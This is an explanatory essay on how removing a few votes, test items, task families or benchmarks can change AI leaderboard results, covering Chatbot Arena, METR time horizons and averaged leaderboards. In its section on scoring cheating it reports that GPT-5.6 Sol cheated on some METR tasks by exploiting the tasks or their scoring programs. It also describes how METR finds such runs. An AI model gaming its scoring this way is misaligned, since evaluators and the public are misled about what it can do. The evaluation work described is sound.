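The two votes that decided first place on Chatbot Arena were both losses by GPT-4-0125-preview to much weaker models. In one, a visitor asked how to make Python classes installable with pip, the standard installation tool. GPT-4-0125-preview gave full instructions with code, but the visitor preferred a shorter answer from Vicuna-13b, a small open model, that broke off mid-sentence. In the other, a student asked for challenging C++ projects to put on a CV. GPT-4-0125-preview suggested projects suited to C++, such as a compiler and a memory allocator, but the student voted for StripedHyena-Nous-7B, which had listed general AI projects such as chatbots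 and recommendation systems.

Huang, Shen and colleagues showed both pairs of answers to GPT-5.1, which rated the GPT-4 answer clearly better each time. They describe the votes as outliers. But one AI model's rating is weak evidence that a vote was a mistake, and the site is meant to record what its visitors prefer. A beginner may well have found the shorter Python answer more useful.

The paper is inconsistent about which model was originally in first place. GPT-4-0125-preview is listed first in some passages, and GPT-4-1106-preview, an earlier version, in others. Only the second account fits the published answers, which show that GPT-4-0125-preview lost both votes. Removing those votes raises its score, so it must have moved from second place to first.

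The Bradley–Terry model uses only the names of the two models and the result, and ignores the prompt and the answers. Any other loss by GPT-4-0125-preview to Vicuna-13b would therefore have had exactly the same influence. The method finds the kinds of result that decide the ranking, but chooses arbitrarily among votes of the same kind.

These results concern models from the GPT-4 era. The two leaders date from November 2023 and January 2024, and the 57,477 votes are a small part of what the site has collected. Another study that Huang, Shen and colleagues cite used about 1.7 million. We can't tell from these data how easily a few votes could change the current leader, because that depends on the current votes and the gap between today's top models.

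### A confirmed reversal and a failed search

When refitting confirms a reversal, the result is certain, because the analyst has removed a specific set of data points and obtained the opposite verdict. This is true even though the analyst used an approximation to choose the points. Refitting confirmed the predicted change of leader in all nine data sets in the table.

A search that finds no reversal proves much less, because the method may have missed a set of data points whose removal would cause one. The numbers in the table are therefore upper limits on the minimum number of deletions needed. For Chatbot Arena with human votes, that minimum is either one or two. For MT-bench with human votes, it could be well below 92. Huang, Shen and colleagues call MT-bench robust to the removal of 1% of its votes, but they acknowledge that their method can miss reversals, so they have shown only that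 their search did not find one.

### How data points mask each other

A data point can have a low influence score because it has already pulled the fitted result towards itself. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) shows this with ordinary linear regression, which fits a line by minimising the squared vertical distances to the points. In its example, 1,000 points lie around a line with a slope of −1, and a single outlier a million units to the right and a million units up changes the fitted slope to almost +1. The fitted line passes almost exactly through the outlier, so the outlier's influence score, which is proportional to its distance from the line, is close to zero. A method that uses these scores to choose which point to drop therefore removes an ordinary point and finds no reversal, even though removing the outlier would return the slope to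 about −1.

Leave-one-out refitting finds this outlier. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, explain the difference with a standard formula for linear regression. The exact effect of removing a point is the estimate from its influence score divided by 1 − h, where h is the point's leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the point determines its own fitted value. The estimate is therefore 10% too small at a leverage of 0.1 and 90% too small at a leverage of 0.9.

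Even the exact effect of removing each point can mislead when several outliers lie close together. Huang, Burt and colleagues generated another 1,000 points with a slope of about −1 and added a cluster of ten points far to the right. The fitted slope was 0.52 with all the points and −0.99 without the cluster. But removing any one of the ten has little effect because the other nine still tilt the line upward, a problem statisticians call masking. Influence scores and leave-one-out refitting both ranked a mix of clustered and ordinary points as the ten most influential, and removing either set left the slope positive.

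Hu and colleagues calculated how large this effect can be. If a data set contains c identical copies of a point, each with leverage h, then removing all of them changes the result by

c(1 − h) / (1 − ch)

times as much as removing one. With two copies and a leverage of 0.4, the combined effect is six times the single effect, whereas adding the single effects would give twice. The opposite can also happen. Two points may each raise the result when an analyst removes one of them, yet removing both may raise it by less than removing only the more influential one. A method that adds up separate effects would then select a point that works against the intended change.

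The usual remedy is to remove the points one at a time. After each removal, the analyst refits the model and recalculates the effect of every remaining point, which gradually reveals points that were masking each other. Huang, Burt and colleagues compared this stepwise method with several others on three artificial and three real data sets, and the stepwise version that uses exact effects found a reversal in all six. One of the real data sets had 65,539 measurements of the activity of two genes. The stepwise method found 172 measurements (0.26%) whose removal reversed the relationship between the genes. The methods that add up the points' separate effects did not reverse it even after removing 1% of the measurements.

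The stepwise method takes longer but is practical for many data sets. On simulated data with 75,000 points and 50 explanatory variables, it took about 76 seconds to remove up to 1% of the points, compared with 0.03 seconds for influence scores alone. If a model takes hours to fit, hundreds of refits could take too long.

It can also fail, because it never puts a point back. Hu and colleagues prove that it misses the worst-case subset whenever that subset excludes the most influential single point. Huang, Burt and colleagues also constructed failures, but found no realistic data on which the version with exact effects failed. Hu and colleagues require the method to find the exact worst-case subset, while Huang, Burt and colleagues accept any small set that reverses the conclusion. The second standard is usually enough for checking a benchmark verdict, since it makes little practical difference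 whether two votes or three decide a ranking.

Huang, Shen and colleagues did not use the stepwise method for their arena rankings. Masking is probably less severe there than in these regression examples, because a vote records only two models and a result, so it can't be an extreme outlier. A model with thousands of votes also depends little on any one of them. Masking is a greater risk for a newly added model with a few dozen votes, and for any search that has to remove a large share of the data, as on MT-bench.

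### Bounds that cover every subset

To show that removing a small set of data points cannot reverse a verdict, an analyst needs a bound that holds for every subset. Moitra and Rohatgi (2023), Freund and Hopkins (2023), and Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) have developed such bounds for linear regression. According to Huang, Burt and colleagues, these algorithms calculate a lower bound on how many data points must be removed to bring a chosen coefficient, such as the slope of a line, to zero. If the lower bound is 50, removing any 49 points cannot reverse the coefficient's sign, even if the points mask each other.

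A lower bound on how many points must be deleted to reverse a conclusion does not identify those points, and it may be much lower than the true minimum. If the bound is 3 and the smallest set confirmed to reverse the conclusion has 90 points, the true minimum could be anywhere from 3 to 90. An analyst therefore needs both a bound and a search for such sets, and learns most when the two numbers are close.

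Moitra and Rohatgi, and Freund and Hopkins, also provide algorithms for upper bounds, which estimate how few removals would be enough. These algorithms may assign fractional weights, which amounts to removing part of a data point, so their results can be hard to turn into a list of whole points. In a study of sparrows' body measurements, removing a single bird reversed one coefficient. Moitra and Rohatgi's algorithm gave the correct number of removals but did not identify the correct bird. For the gene data, one version of Freund and Hopkins's algorithm returned 172 measurements, but removing them left the slope slightly above zero. Lists from these algorithms need to be checked by refitting the model, just as lists from influence scores do.

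The calculations also become slow as the number of coefficients grows. Moitra and Rohatgi proved that the time needed to find the exact minimum grows as the number of data points raised to a power, and that this power increases with the number of coefficients. In the simulated data with 50 explanatory variables, their upper-bound algorithm took about an hour. Hu and colleagues note that the proven guarantees apply only in narrow settings, such as regressions with very few variables.

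None of these bounds can currently certify an arena ranking. They apply to linear regression, while the Bradley–Terry model is a form of logistic regression, which predicts probabilities and in which each data point's influence changes nonlinearly. Chatbot Arena's data also include at least 45 models, each with its own score, so the regression has many variables rather than very few.

### From votes to test items

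Item response theory is also a form of logistic regression, so the same method applies to benchmark items. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, use a version that gives each item a second number besides its difficulty bⱼ. The probability that a model with ability θ solves item j is

pⱼ(θ) = 1 / (1 + e^−aⱼ(θ − bⱼ)),

where aⱼ, the item's discrimination, measures how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. They took the published answers of 102 models to six benchmarks and, for each benchmark, estimated the abilities of the models and the properties of the items together. To assess a new model, they keep the item properties fixed and estimate only its ability. Their aim is to select the most informative items for each model, so that a test can be shorter. They do not look for items that decide a verdict, but their formulas make this possible.

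If the item properties are fixed and the verdict is whether a model's ability reaches a threshold t, an analyst can find the flip count and the deletion count exactly. The pull of item j is aⱼ(uⱼ − pⱼ(θ)), where uⱼ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The estimated ability is the θ at which the pulls add to zero. Since every pull falls as θ rises, the estimate is below t exactly when the sum of the pulls at t is negative.

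For a model that has passed, this sum is positive or zero at t. Deleting a solved item lowers the sum by aⱼ(1 − pⱼ(t)), and changing a right answer to a wrong one lowers it by aⱼ. The analyst sorts the solved items by one of these amounts and subtracts the amounts, largest first, until the sum is negative. The number of subtractions is the deletion count or the flip count, and finding it doesn't require influence scores or refitting. Hofmann and colleagues also include a prior assumption about ability in their estimates, which only adds a constant to the sum.

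The two counts can depend on different items. Suppose the threshold is an ability of 0 and a model has solved an easy item with high discrimination (a = 2, b = −1) and a hard item with lower discrimination (a = 1, b = 2). A model at the threshold would solve the easy item 88% of the time and the hard one 12% of the time. Deleting the easy item lowers the sum by 0.24, and deleting the hard one lowers it by 0.88. Changing an answer from correct to incorrect lowers the sum by 2 for the easy item and by 1 for the hard one. An analyst should therefore start with hard items the model solved when looking for questions that don't belong in the test, and with high-discrimination items when looking for wrong answer keys.

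In the simplest version of item response theory, all items have the same discrimination. Every changed answer then has the same effect, so the analyst can find the flip count by counting, as with plain accuracy. The effect of deleting an item, however, depends on its difficulty.

Comparing two models is harder because each item affects both abilities and there is no fixed threshold. The analyst can calculate how much each item influences the gap between the two abilities, remove the most influential items and estimate both abilities again, as Huang, Shen and colleagues did with votes.

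If the item properties are not fixed, removing an item removes all 102 models' answers to it. This changes the models' estimated abilities, which in turn changes the estimated difficulty of the other items. The item's influence score is then the sum of the influence scores of those answers. This sum can be wrong in the same ways as for any other group of points removed together, so only a complete refit can confirm a reversal. Hofmann and colleagues fit their models by random sampling, so two fits to the same data can differ slightly. A reversal counts only if it is larger than this variation.

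Item response theory may also reduce the effect of some faulty items. Hofmann and colleagues found that many items with low discrimination had wrong answer keys. Low-discrimination items get little weight in the ability estimate, so they are less likely to be pivotal than they would be under a plain average.

An analyst also has to decide whether to remove single answers or whole questions. MT-bench's 3,355 human votes cover only 80 questions, with about 42 votes per question. The 92 votes that decided its leader could come from a few questions or from most of them. To find out whether the ranking depends on a few badly chosen questions, the analyst would have to remove all the votes on a question at once and refit the model.

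## Removing task families and splits: the case of METR's time horizons

METR has published several refits of its time horizons that each leave out a whole group of related tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a skilled human takes, at which METR's fitted curve gives the model a 50% chance of success. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, the estimate is 12 hours, but it falls to about 7 hours without 34 of the roughly 230 tasks.

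### Why related tasks belong together

A task family is a group of similar tasks whose results tend to be correlated. METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite has about 80 families of 1 to 20 tasks each. METR describes them in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a review of its own statistical choices.

A single cause, such as a faulty scoring program or a model's training on similar problems, can affect every task in a family. If an analyst removes only one of the tasks, the others can mask that task's effect on the result, as clustered outliers do in a regression.

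Repeated attempts at one task are even more closely related. METR's web page of estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts would therefore have added little information about most of these tasks.

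METR reduces the influence of large families by giving each task a weight of 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family. In a family of 16 tasks, each task has a weight of 1/4, so the family has a total weight of 4. It would have a weight of 16 if every task counted equally, and 1 if every family did. METR found that dropping these weights changes the time horizons by less than 10%.

### The curve behind a time horizon

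The suite draws on three sets of tasks. SWAA has 66 short software tasks, many of which take a person seconds. HCAST has 157 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. RE-Bench has five machine learning research tasks, which each take a skilled engineer about eight hours. For most tasks, METR pays professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts. When it has no successful attempt, it estimates the time.

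For each AI model, METR fits a curve in which the probability of success on a task of length t is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−β(log h − log t)).

Here h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope, which measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This resembles item response theory, with log h as the AI model's ability and log t as the item's difficulty. But the difficulty comes from human working time instead of the AI models' answers, and the slope varies by AI model instead of by item.

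The same curve gives the 80% horizon, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β). The shallower the slope, the further the 80% horizon falls below the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.6 the 80% horizon is only about 1 hour 10 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6 if the logarithms are natural.

METR chooses h and β separately for each AI model to make that model's observed results as probable as possible. Removing a task therefore requires refitting only these two numbers for each model, which takes very little computing time.

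### Which tasks pull hardest

If Sᵢ is the model's success rate on task i, pᵢ is the rate the curve predicts and wᵢ is the task's weight, the best values of h and β satisfy two equations:

w₁(S₁ − p₁) + w₂(S₂ − p₂) + … = 0

w₁(S₁ − p₁)(log h − log t₁) + w₂(S₂ − p₂)(log h − log t₂) + … = 0

The first equation makes the weighted total of successes match the curve's prediction. The second multiplies each difference between result and prediction by the distance between the task's length and the horizon on a logarithmic scale, so it also depends on the task lengths at which those differences occur.

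The table shows how much a single task contributes to each sum for a model with Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours and slope of 0.6. Each task is the only one in its family, so its weight is 1. A negative contribution to the second sum makes the curve shallower.

| Task length | Predicted success | Result | First sum | Second sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | success | +0.02 | +0.12 |
| 1 minute | 98% | failure | −0.98 | −6.5 |
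| 4 hours | 66% | success | +0.34 | +0.37 |
| 4 hours | 66% | failure | −0.66 | −0.72 |
| 24 hours | 40% | success | +0.60 | −0.42 |
| 24 hours | 40% | failure | −0.40 | +0.28 |

A failure on the one-minute task affects the slope about nine times as much as a failure on the four-hour task, because the result is more surprising and the task is much further from the horizon. A success on a 24-hour task also makes the curve shallower, but only slightly.

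Solving the two equations together gives each task's effect on the horizon. Let xᵢ = log tᵢ − log h, which is negative for tasks shorter than the horizon. The influence score of task i on log h is then proportional to

wᵢ(Sᵢ − pᵢ)(q − m xᵢ),

where m and q are the averages of x and x² over the suite. In these averages each task counts in proportion to wᵢpᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so the tasks with the least predictable results count most.

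If the suite has many tasks on both sides of the horizon, m is close to zero and q − m xᵢ is positive, so a failure lowers the horizon. But if the horizon is close to the length of the longest tasks, most of the informative tasks are shorter than the horizon and m is negative. For a very short task, q − m xᵢ can then be negative, in which case a failure raises the horizon.

Suppose a suite has equally weighted tasks spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one second to 30 hours. If a model has a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, failing a task longer than about 12 minutes lowers the horizon, and failing a shorter one raises it. With a one-hour horizon and the same slope, failing any task in the suite lowers the horizon.

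### A better record and a lower horizon

METR found this effect in Opus 4.6's results. When it counted every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as a success and refitted the curve, the headline figure, the 50% horizon, fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours.

The original curve is shallow because Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very easy tasks. A steep curve would make those failures extremely improbable, so the fitted curve is shallower. This lowers the predicted success on fairly short tasks and raises it on very long ones. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so there are few results on very long tasks to correct the curve. Among the models METR tested, only Opus 4.6 had a substantially lower 50% horizon after the change, which is consistent with its horizon being the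 closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks.

An analyst looking for faulty items should therefore check short tasks as well as those near the horizon. A broken scoring program on a one-minute task could raise a strong model's estimated horizon. The flip count is also less straightforward than with plain accuracy, because turning a wrong answer into a right one always raises accuracy but may not raise the horizon.

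### Removing the public tasks

Most of METR's tasks are private, but 34 have public problem statements and solutions: 1 from SWAA, 28 from HCAST and all 5 from RE-Bench. Models could have learned these solutions during training, so METR refitted the curves without those tasks.

Most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5–10%, some up and some down. Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The 80% horizons generally changed more, and those of many recent models fell.

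To find the reason, METR compared Opus 4.6 with Claude Opus 4.5 on the six public tasks that Opus 4.5 had not solved every time.

| Task | Set | Opus 4.5 success rate | Opus 4.6 success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| local research, "which does worse" | HCAST | 0% | 0% |
| symbolic regression, level 2 | HCAST | 0% | 83% |
| train a small language model for chat | RE-Bench | 0% | 100% |
| solve coding-contest problems in Rust | RE-Bench | 25% | 100% |
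| small scaling-law experiment | RE-Bench | 25% | 86% |
| repair scrambled embeddings | RE-Bench | 50% | 100% |

METR concludes that RE-Bench accounts for almost all of the effect. The curve gives Opus 4.6 about a 56% chance of completing an eight-hour task, so a perfect record on several such tasks raises the horizon. In the AXRP interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, a METR researcher, describes the last task in the table. The model being tested has to work out how to restore a neural network's scrambled embeddings, which are the lists of numbers the network uses to represent words.

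METR found no sign that contamination explained the high scores. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks did not suggest that Opus 4.6 had memorised the RE-Bench tasks. These tasks reward repeated improvement of a measurable result, and Opus 4.6 also did well on similar tasks in Anthropic's own tests. METR therefore thinks the successes are genuine and that the drop shows how much a few tasks can matter.

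A search by family alone could have missed this. METR's labels appear to put each RE-Bench task in its own family, so removing one family at a time would leave the other four RE-Bench tasks in place. The five tasks share the same kind of work and the same public status. An analyst should therefore also group tasks by source, subject, length and public availability, since a problem or a particular strength may be concentrated in any of these groups.

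The refit affects the size of Opus 4.6's lead more than its rank. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that Opus 4.6's 12-hour estimate was twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. If GPT-5.2's horizon of about 6 hours changed by no more than 10% on private tasks, Opus 4.6 would still lead, but only by a factor of 1.1 to 1.3, so the claim that the horizon had doubled in two months would no longer hold.

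### Resampling families for the confidence interval

METR calculates its confidence intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap, a method that builds many artificial data sets by drawing from the real one. It works in four steps:

1. Draw families at random, allowing repeats, until the sample has as many families as the original.
2. Within each chosen family, draw tasks in the same way.
3. Within each chosen task, draw the model's attempts in the same way.
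4. Recalculate the weights, fit the curve and record the horizon.

After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the recorded horizons forms the interval. A typical sample leaves out about 37% of the 80 families and includes others more than once. The interval therefore reflects how much the horizon depends on which families METR happened to include.

For Opus 4.6, this interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. Lee quotes Rein's warning about such estimates: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The private-only figure of 7 hours 11 minutes is inside the interval, so although the five RE-Bench tasks had a large effect, METR had already allowed for changes of that size.

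The interval does not show which families would move the horizon most, but an analyst can find out by refitting the curve without every possible set of one, two or three families. Such a brute-force search was impossible for the 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena. With 80 families, there are 80 single removals, 3,160 pairs and 82,160 sets of three, so the search would take 85,400 curve fits for one model. One of the original paper's main authors wrote on METR's website that its full analysis already involves about 300,000 fits, most of them for confidence intervals. The search would take less than a third as many and would give the exact worst-case subset of up to three families, without influence scores.

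METR resamples each model's results independently, but a task family that is hard for one model is often hard for another. The author says that intervals for comparisons between models are therefore somewhat narrower than the separate intervals suggest. To calculate a comparison interval, an analyst would draw the same families and tasks for both models in each resample and record the ratio of their horizons.

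### Testing the curve on families it has not seen

METR also removes task families to test how well its curve predicts new results. In leave-one-family-out validation, it fits a model's curve without that model's attempts on one family, predicts the success rates on the missing tasks, and compares them with the real results. It repeats this for every family. Leaving out single tasks would make the test too easy, because the curve would still be fitted to results on similar tasks in the same family.

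METR used this test to compare the standard curve with about ten alternatives. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted best. Estimating a separate slope for each model apparently adds more error than it removes. Several other curves, including the standard one, predicted almost as well, so the test does not identify one correct horizon.

The alternatives included curves that level off just below 100% success, curves with less extreme predictions for very short tasks, and smoothing methods that assume no fixed shape. Among the reasonable ones, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of 2. Most alternatives gave a lower 50% horizon than the standard curve, by up to 35% for recent models. The effect was smaller for most other models.

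Until 3 March 2026, METR's fitting procedure also mistakenly penalised steep slopes, which made the curves too shallow. Correcting this lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected earlier models less.

### Uncertain task lengths

Every curve depends on the task lengths, which are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts take between a third and three times a task's true length. Where METR had to estimate a task's length, 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks that appear longest are especially likely to have overestimated lengths, which tends to inflate the horizons of the strongest models.

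METR tried two corrections. The first treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10–15%. The second added artificial noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizon changed, and worked backwards to estimate the horizon without noise. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, but METR considers that figure very uncertain and can't rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%.

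| Change to the data or method | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 11 h 59 min |
| Successes on all tasks under 15 minutes | 9 h |
| Other reasonable curve shapes | up to about 35% lower |
| Estimated correction for noisy task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the noise correction | 5 h 20 min |

All these figures are within the interval of 5 to 66 hours but lower than the published estimate. A reader asking whether Opus 4.6 could complete day-long tasks half the time should therefore give more weight to the lower part of the interval. Some other uncertainties, however, suggest longer horizons. METR leaves out failed human attempts when it calculates task lengths, although a failure often means that a task takes longer than the successful times suggest. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found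 that including failed attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%.

ErnestScribbler also carried the uncertainty in human times through the calculation, which widened the confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error would have a larger effect. If METR's human testers were consistently faster or slower than typical professionals, by about as much as individual testers differ from one another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3.

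### How to score cheating

The largest change in a reported horizon came from a scoring decision. In June 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated. Presumably, counting those runs as failures gives the lowest figure, leaving them out gives the middle one, and counting them as successes gives the highest. METR did not regard the figures as robust.

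Cheating here means getting a passing score by exploiting the task or its scoring program instead of doing the intended work. METR searches for it with language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review the suspicious runs and decide whether to change the scores. A single decision about what counts as cheating can therefore change results in many task families, although it removes no tasks.

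The figures differ so much partly because two of them are beyond the range of the task suite. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. If GPT-5.6 Sol's success curve had the same slope as Opus 4.6's, its predicted success on an eight-hour task would be 55% with a horizon of 11.3 hours, 79% with a horizon of 71 hours, and 89% with a horizon of 270 hours. In a set of ten such tasks, one more success would account for the difference between 71 and 270 hours. If a model solved every task, the curve would have no finite horizon.

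None of the three treatments is right for every purpose. Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model did the intended work, but it may understate the model's ability, since the model might have been able to complete some of those tasks without cheating. Excluding the runs avoids assuming that the model would have failed, but if models cheat most on tasks they find difficult, the remaining results will be too favourable. Counting cheating as success measures the ability to get a passing score by any means. Anyone who cites a time horizon for a safety decision should say which treatment produced it.

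### Fourteen tasks between one and four hours

Earlier, in December 2025, the essay *How to game the METR plot* had criticized METR's original suite of about 170 tasks, introduced in March 2025. It pointed out that the best models' horizons that year were between one and four hours, a range with only 14 tasks. Descriptions of HCAST's tasks were public, so a developer could have trained a model on similar ones. The essay does not accuse any company of doing so deliberately, but notes that many of these tasks involve machine learning or cybersecurity, areas where developers were already working to improve their models.

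The author's main example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose horizon METR estimated at 59 minutes. The model succeeded on about 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours, but on none of those that take two to four hours. The longer group had only six tasks, mostly cybersecurity contests. The author suspects, without offering direct evidence, that Anthropic had avoided training the model in cybersecurity for safety reasons. If so, the model failed these tasks because of their subject rather than their length.

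The 14 tasks between one and four hours spanned two doublings, so there were about seven tasks per doubling. If a model solved every task up to its horizon and none beyond it, solving one more would raise the horizon by about 10%, and solving two more by about 22%. This is only a rough guide, because real models solve some long tasks and fail some short ones. But a METR author says it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best, and in this range one or two tasks could make that difference.

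The horizon also depends on tasks outside those 14, because the curve uses results from the whole suite. A failure on a one-minute task can affect the curve more than a failure on a three-hour one. One commenter on the essay instead estimated success at each length only from tasks of similar length. The intervals were somewhat wider because each estimate used less data, but the overall trend was similar.

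METR staff accepted part of the criticism. One of the original paper's authors replied that the limited number and distribution of tasks was near the top of the list of problems with time horizons. A later statement on METR's website says that the lack of tasks longer than two hours was becoming a problem. The original time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, it notes, was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The statement's author had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

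They disagreed with the essay's further claim that METR's choice of curve almost guarantees an exponential trend. The essay had recovered a similar trend from each model's overall accuracy, without using results on individual tasks. A METR employee, speaking personally, replaced the logistic curve with a straight line and still found exponential growth, although some models' error bars became very large. The employee attributed the trend to two features of the data. The tasks' lengths are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, so equal gains in score multiply the horizon by similar amounts, and the models' scores have risen at a roughly steady rate. This supports the essay's point that horizons and accuracy contain much of the same information, but no choice of curve guarantees that scores will rise steadily.

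### One model's level and the trend over years

A few tasks can change one model's horizon a lot without changing the trend much. Lee gives a horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released 35 months later. That is a 180-fold increase, or a doubling every 4.7 months. If Opus 4.6's horizon is instead 7 hours 11 minutes, the increase is 108-fold, or a doubling every 5.2 months. Lowering Opus 4.6's horizon by 40% lengthens the doubling time by only 11%, and the effect would be smaller in a trend fitted to many models.

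ErnestScribbler's results show the same pattern. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, including those that changed the horizons by large amounts. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor does not affect the doubling time.

*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* questions METR's estimated task lengths and refits the trend using only the tasks with times from successful human attempts. The extrapolated trend still reached month-long tasks before 2030. A second refit, using only HCAST's fully private tasks, moved the date to 2039, but it excluded all the SWAA tasks, the only ones the oldest models could solve. With SWAA restored, the date was mid-2030.

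One of METR's authors explained why the first version of that test had so little statistical power. Keeping only 32 of 170 tasks makes the error bars about 2.3 times as wide (√(170/32)). Without the short tasks, the trend also covers only about two years instead of six, which makes the error bars on its slope another three times as wide, or 6.9 times in total. When the author repeated the test on recent models without SWAA and RE-Bench, the 80% interval for month-long tasks ran from early 2026 to mid-2047, which is too wide to support or contradict the original trend.

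The long-run trend therefore held in the refits that kept enough data to estimate it. But these refits can't rule out an error that grows with task length. METR has few human completion times for its longest tasks, and if it consistently overestimated or underestimated how long they take, it would misjudge how fast recent models have improved. ErnestScribbler raises a related concern that METR may have assigned its stronger testers to harder tasks, but could not check this with the published data.

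Equal multiples of task length may not represent equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose almost steadily elsewhere. Increasing a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the rapid growth in horizons while models were in the 2 to 30 minute range may reflect the choice of tasks more than unusually fast progress.

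Recent trends depend more on the task suite than the long-run trend does. When METR (2026) replaced the original suite with Time Horizon 1.1 in January, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%, while the horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%. Because horizons fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the estimated doubling time since 2024 dropped from 109 days to 89.

METR published another update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds more open-ended tasks and some that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. The longer tasks should help to estimate the upper end of the curve, which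 Opus 4.6 had nearly reached. But human times for such tasks are harder to obtain, and scoring some of the open-ended work requires judgement. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers, who scored them, found none useful. The refits of Time Horizon 1.1 therefore can't show which tasks determine the newer results.

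## Removing whole benchmarks from a combined score

METR calculates time horizons from three sets of tasks within one suite. Many leaderboards instead combine scores from several separate benchmarks into one score, usually by taking a plain average. An analyst can test such a score by recalculating it without each benchmark in turn, with every subset of the benchmarks, or with different weights. If the score is a plain average, the analyst needs only the published benchmark scores to do this.

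### How one benchmark can decide the lead

In this invented example, five models take three benchmarks.

| Model | Maths | Coding | Science | Average | Average without science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 72 | 92 | 78 | 71 |
| B | 76 | 74 | 81 | 77 | 75 |
| C | 68 | 66 | 76 | 70 | 67 |
| D | 58 | 60 | 68 | 62 | 59 |
| E | 50 | 48 | 58 | 52 | 49 |

Model A is 11 points ahead of B in science, but 6 behind in maths and 2 behind in coding, so its total lead is 3 points. Removing a benchmark reverses the order if A's lead on that benchmark is larger than its total lead, which is true only of science. As with test items, an analyst finds the deletion count by subtracting the leader's largest advantages until the lead is gone.

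Comparing all the models on every subset takes more work. Three benchmarks have 7 non-empty subsets and six have 63, but 41 have more than two trillion.

Removing a benchmark sets its weight to zero, so a less drastic test is to change the weights. If maths and coding each keep a weight of 1, B takes the lead once the weight of science falls below 8/11, or about 0.73. When nobody has a strong reason to choose particular weights, an analyst can draw many sets of weights at random and count how often the leader changes.

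Weights can also change by accident. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that splitting one benchmark into two similar ones roughly doubles its weight. If the makers of the invented leaderboard split maths into algebra and geometry, and B were 6 points ahead on each, B would lead overall even though no question had changed.

### Kendall's tau

Researchers often measure how similar two rankings are with Kendall's tau. They take every pair of models and check whether both rankings put the pair in the same order. Ignoring ties,

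tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Five models form ten pairs, and removing science changes the order of only one pair, A and B. Tau is therefore (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. It would also be 0.8 if D and E had swapped instead and A had kept its lead.

In a long ranking, a change at the top has almost no effect on tau. If the leader of 4,576 models drops to fourth and the others keep their order, only 3 of about 10.5 million pairs change order, and tau stays above 0.999999. A high tau therefore doesn't show that the leader's position is secure, which needs a separate check.

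### Six benchmarks and 4,576 models

Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, used data on 4,576 models to test the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which the AI company Hugging Face launched in 2024. The leaderboard averages six benchmarks: IFEval (following instructions), BBH and MuSR (reasoning), MATH (mathematics), GPQA (science) and MMLU-Pro (general knowledge).

| Benchmarks kept | Tau against the full ranking | Effect on the leading models |
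|---|---|---|
| All except MMLU-Pro | 0.946 | leader drops to fourth; nine of the top ten remain |
| All except IFEval | 0.83 | not reported |
| Best set of four: IFEval, BBH, MATH, MMLU-Pro | 0.943 | not reported |
| Worst set of four | 0.764 | not reported |
| IFEval, MATH, MuSR | 0.837 | five of the top ten remain |

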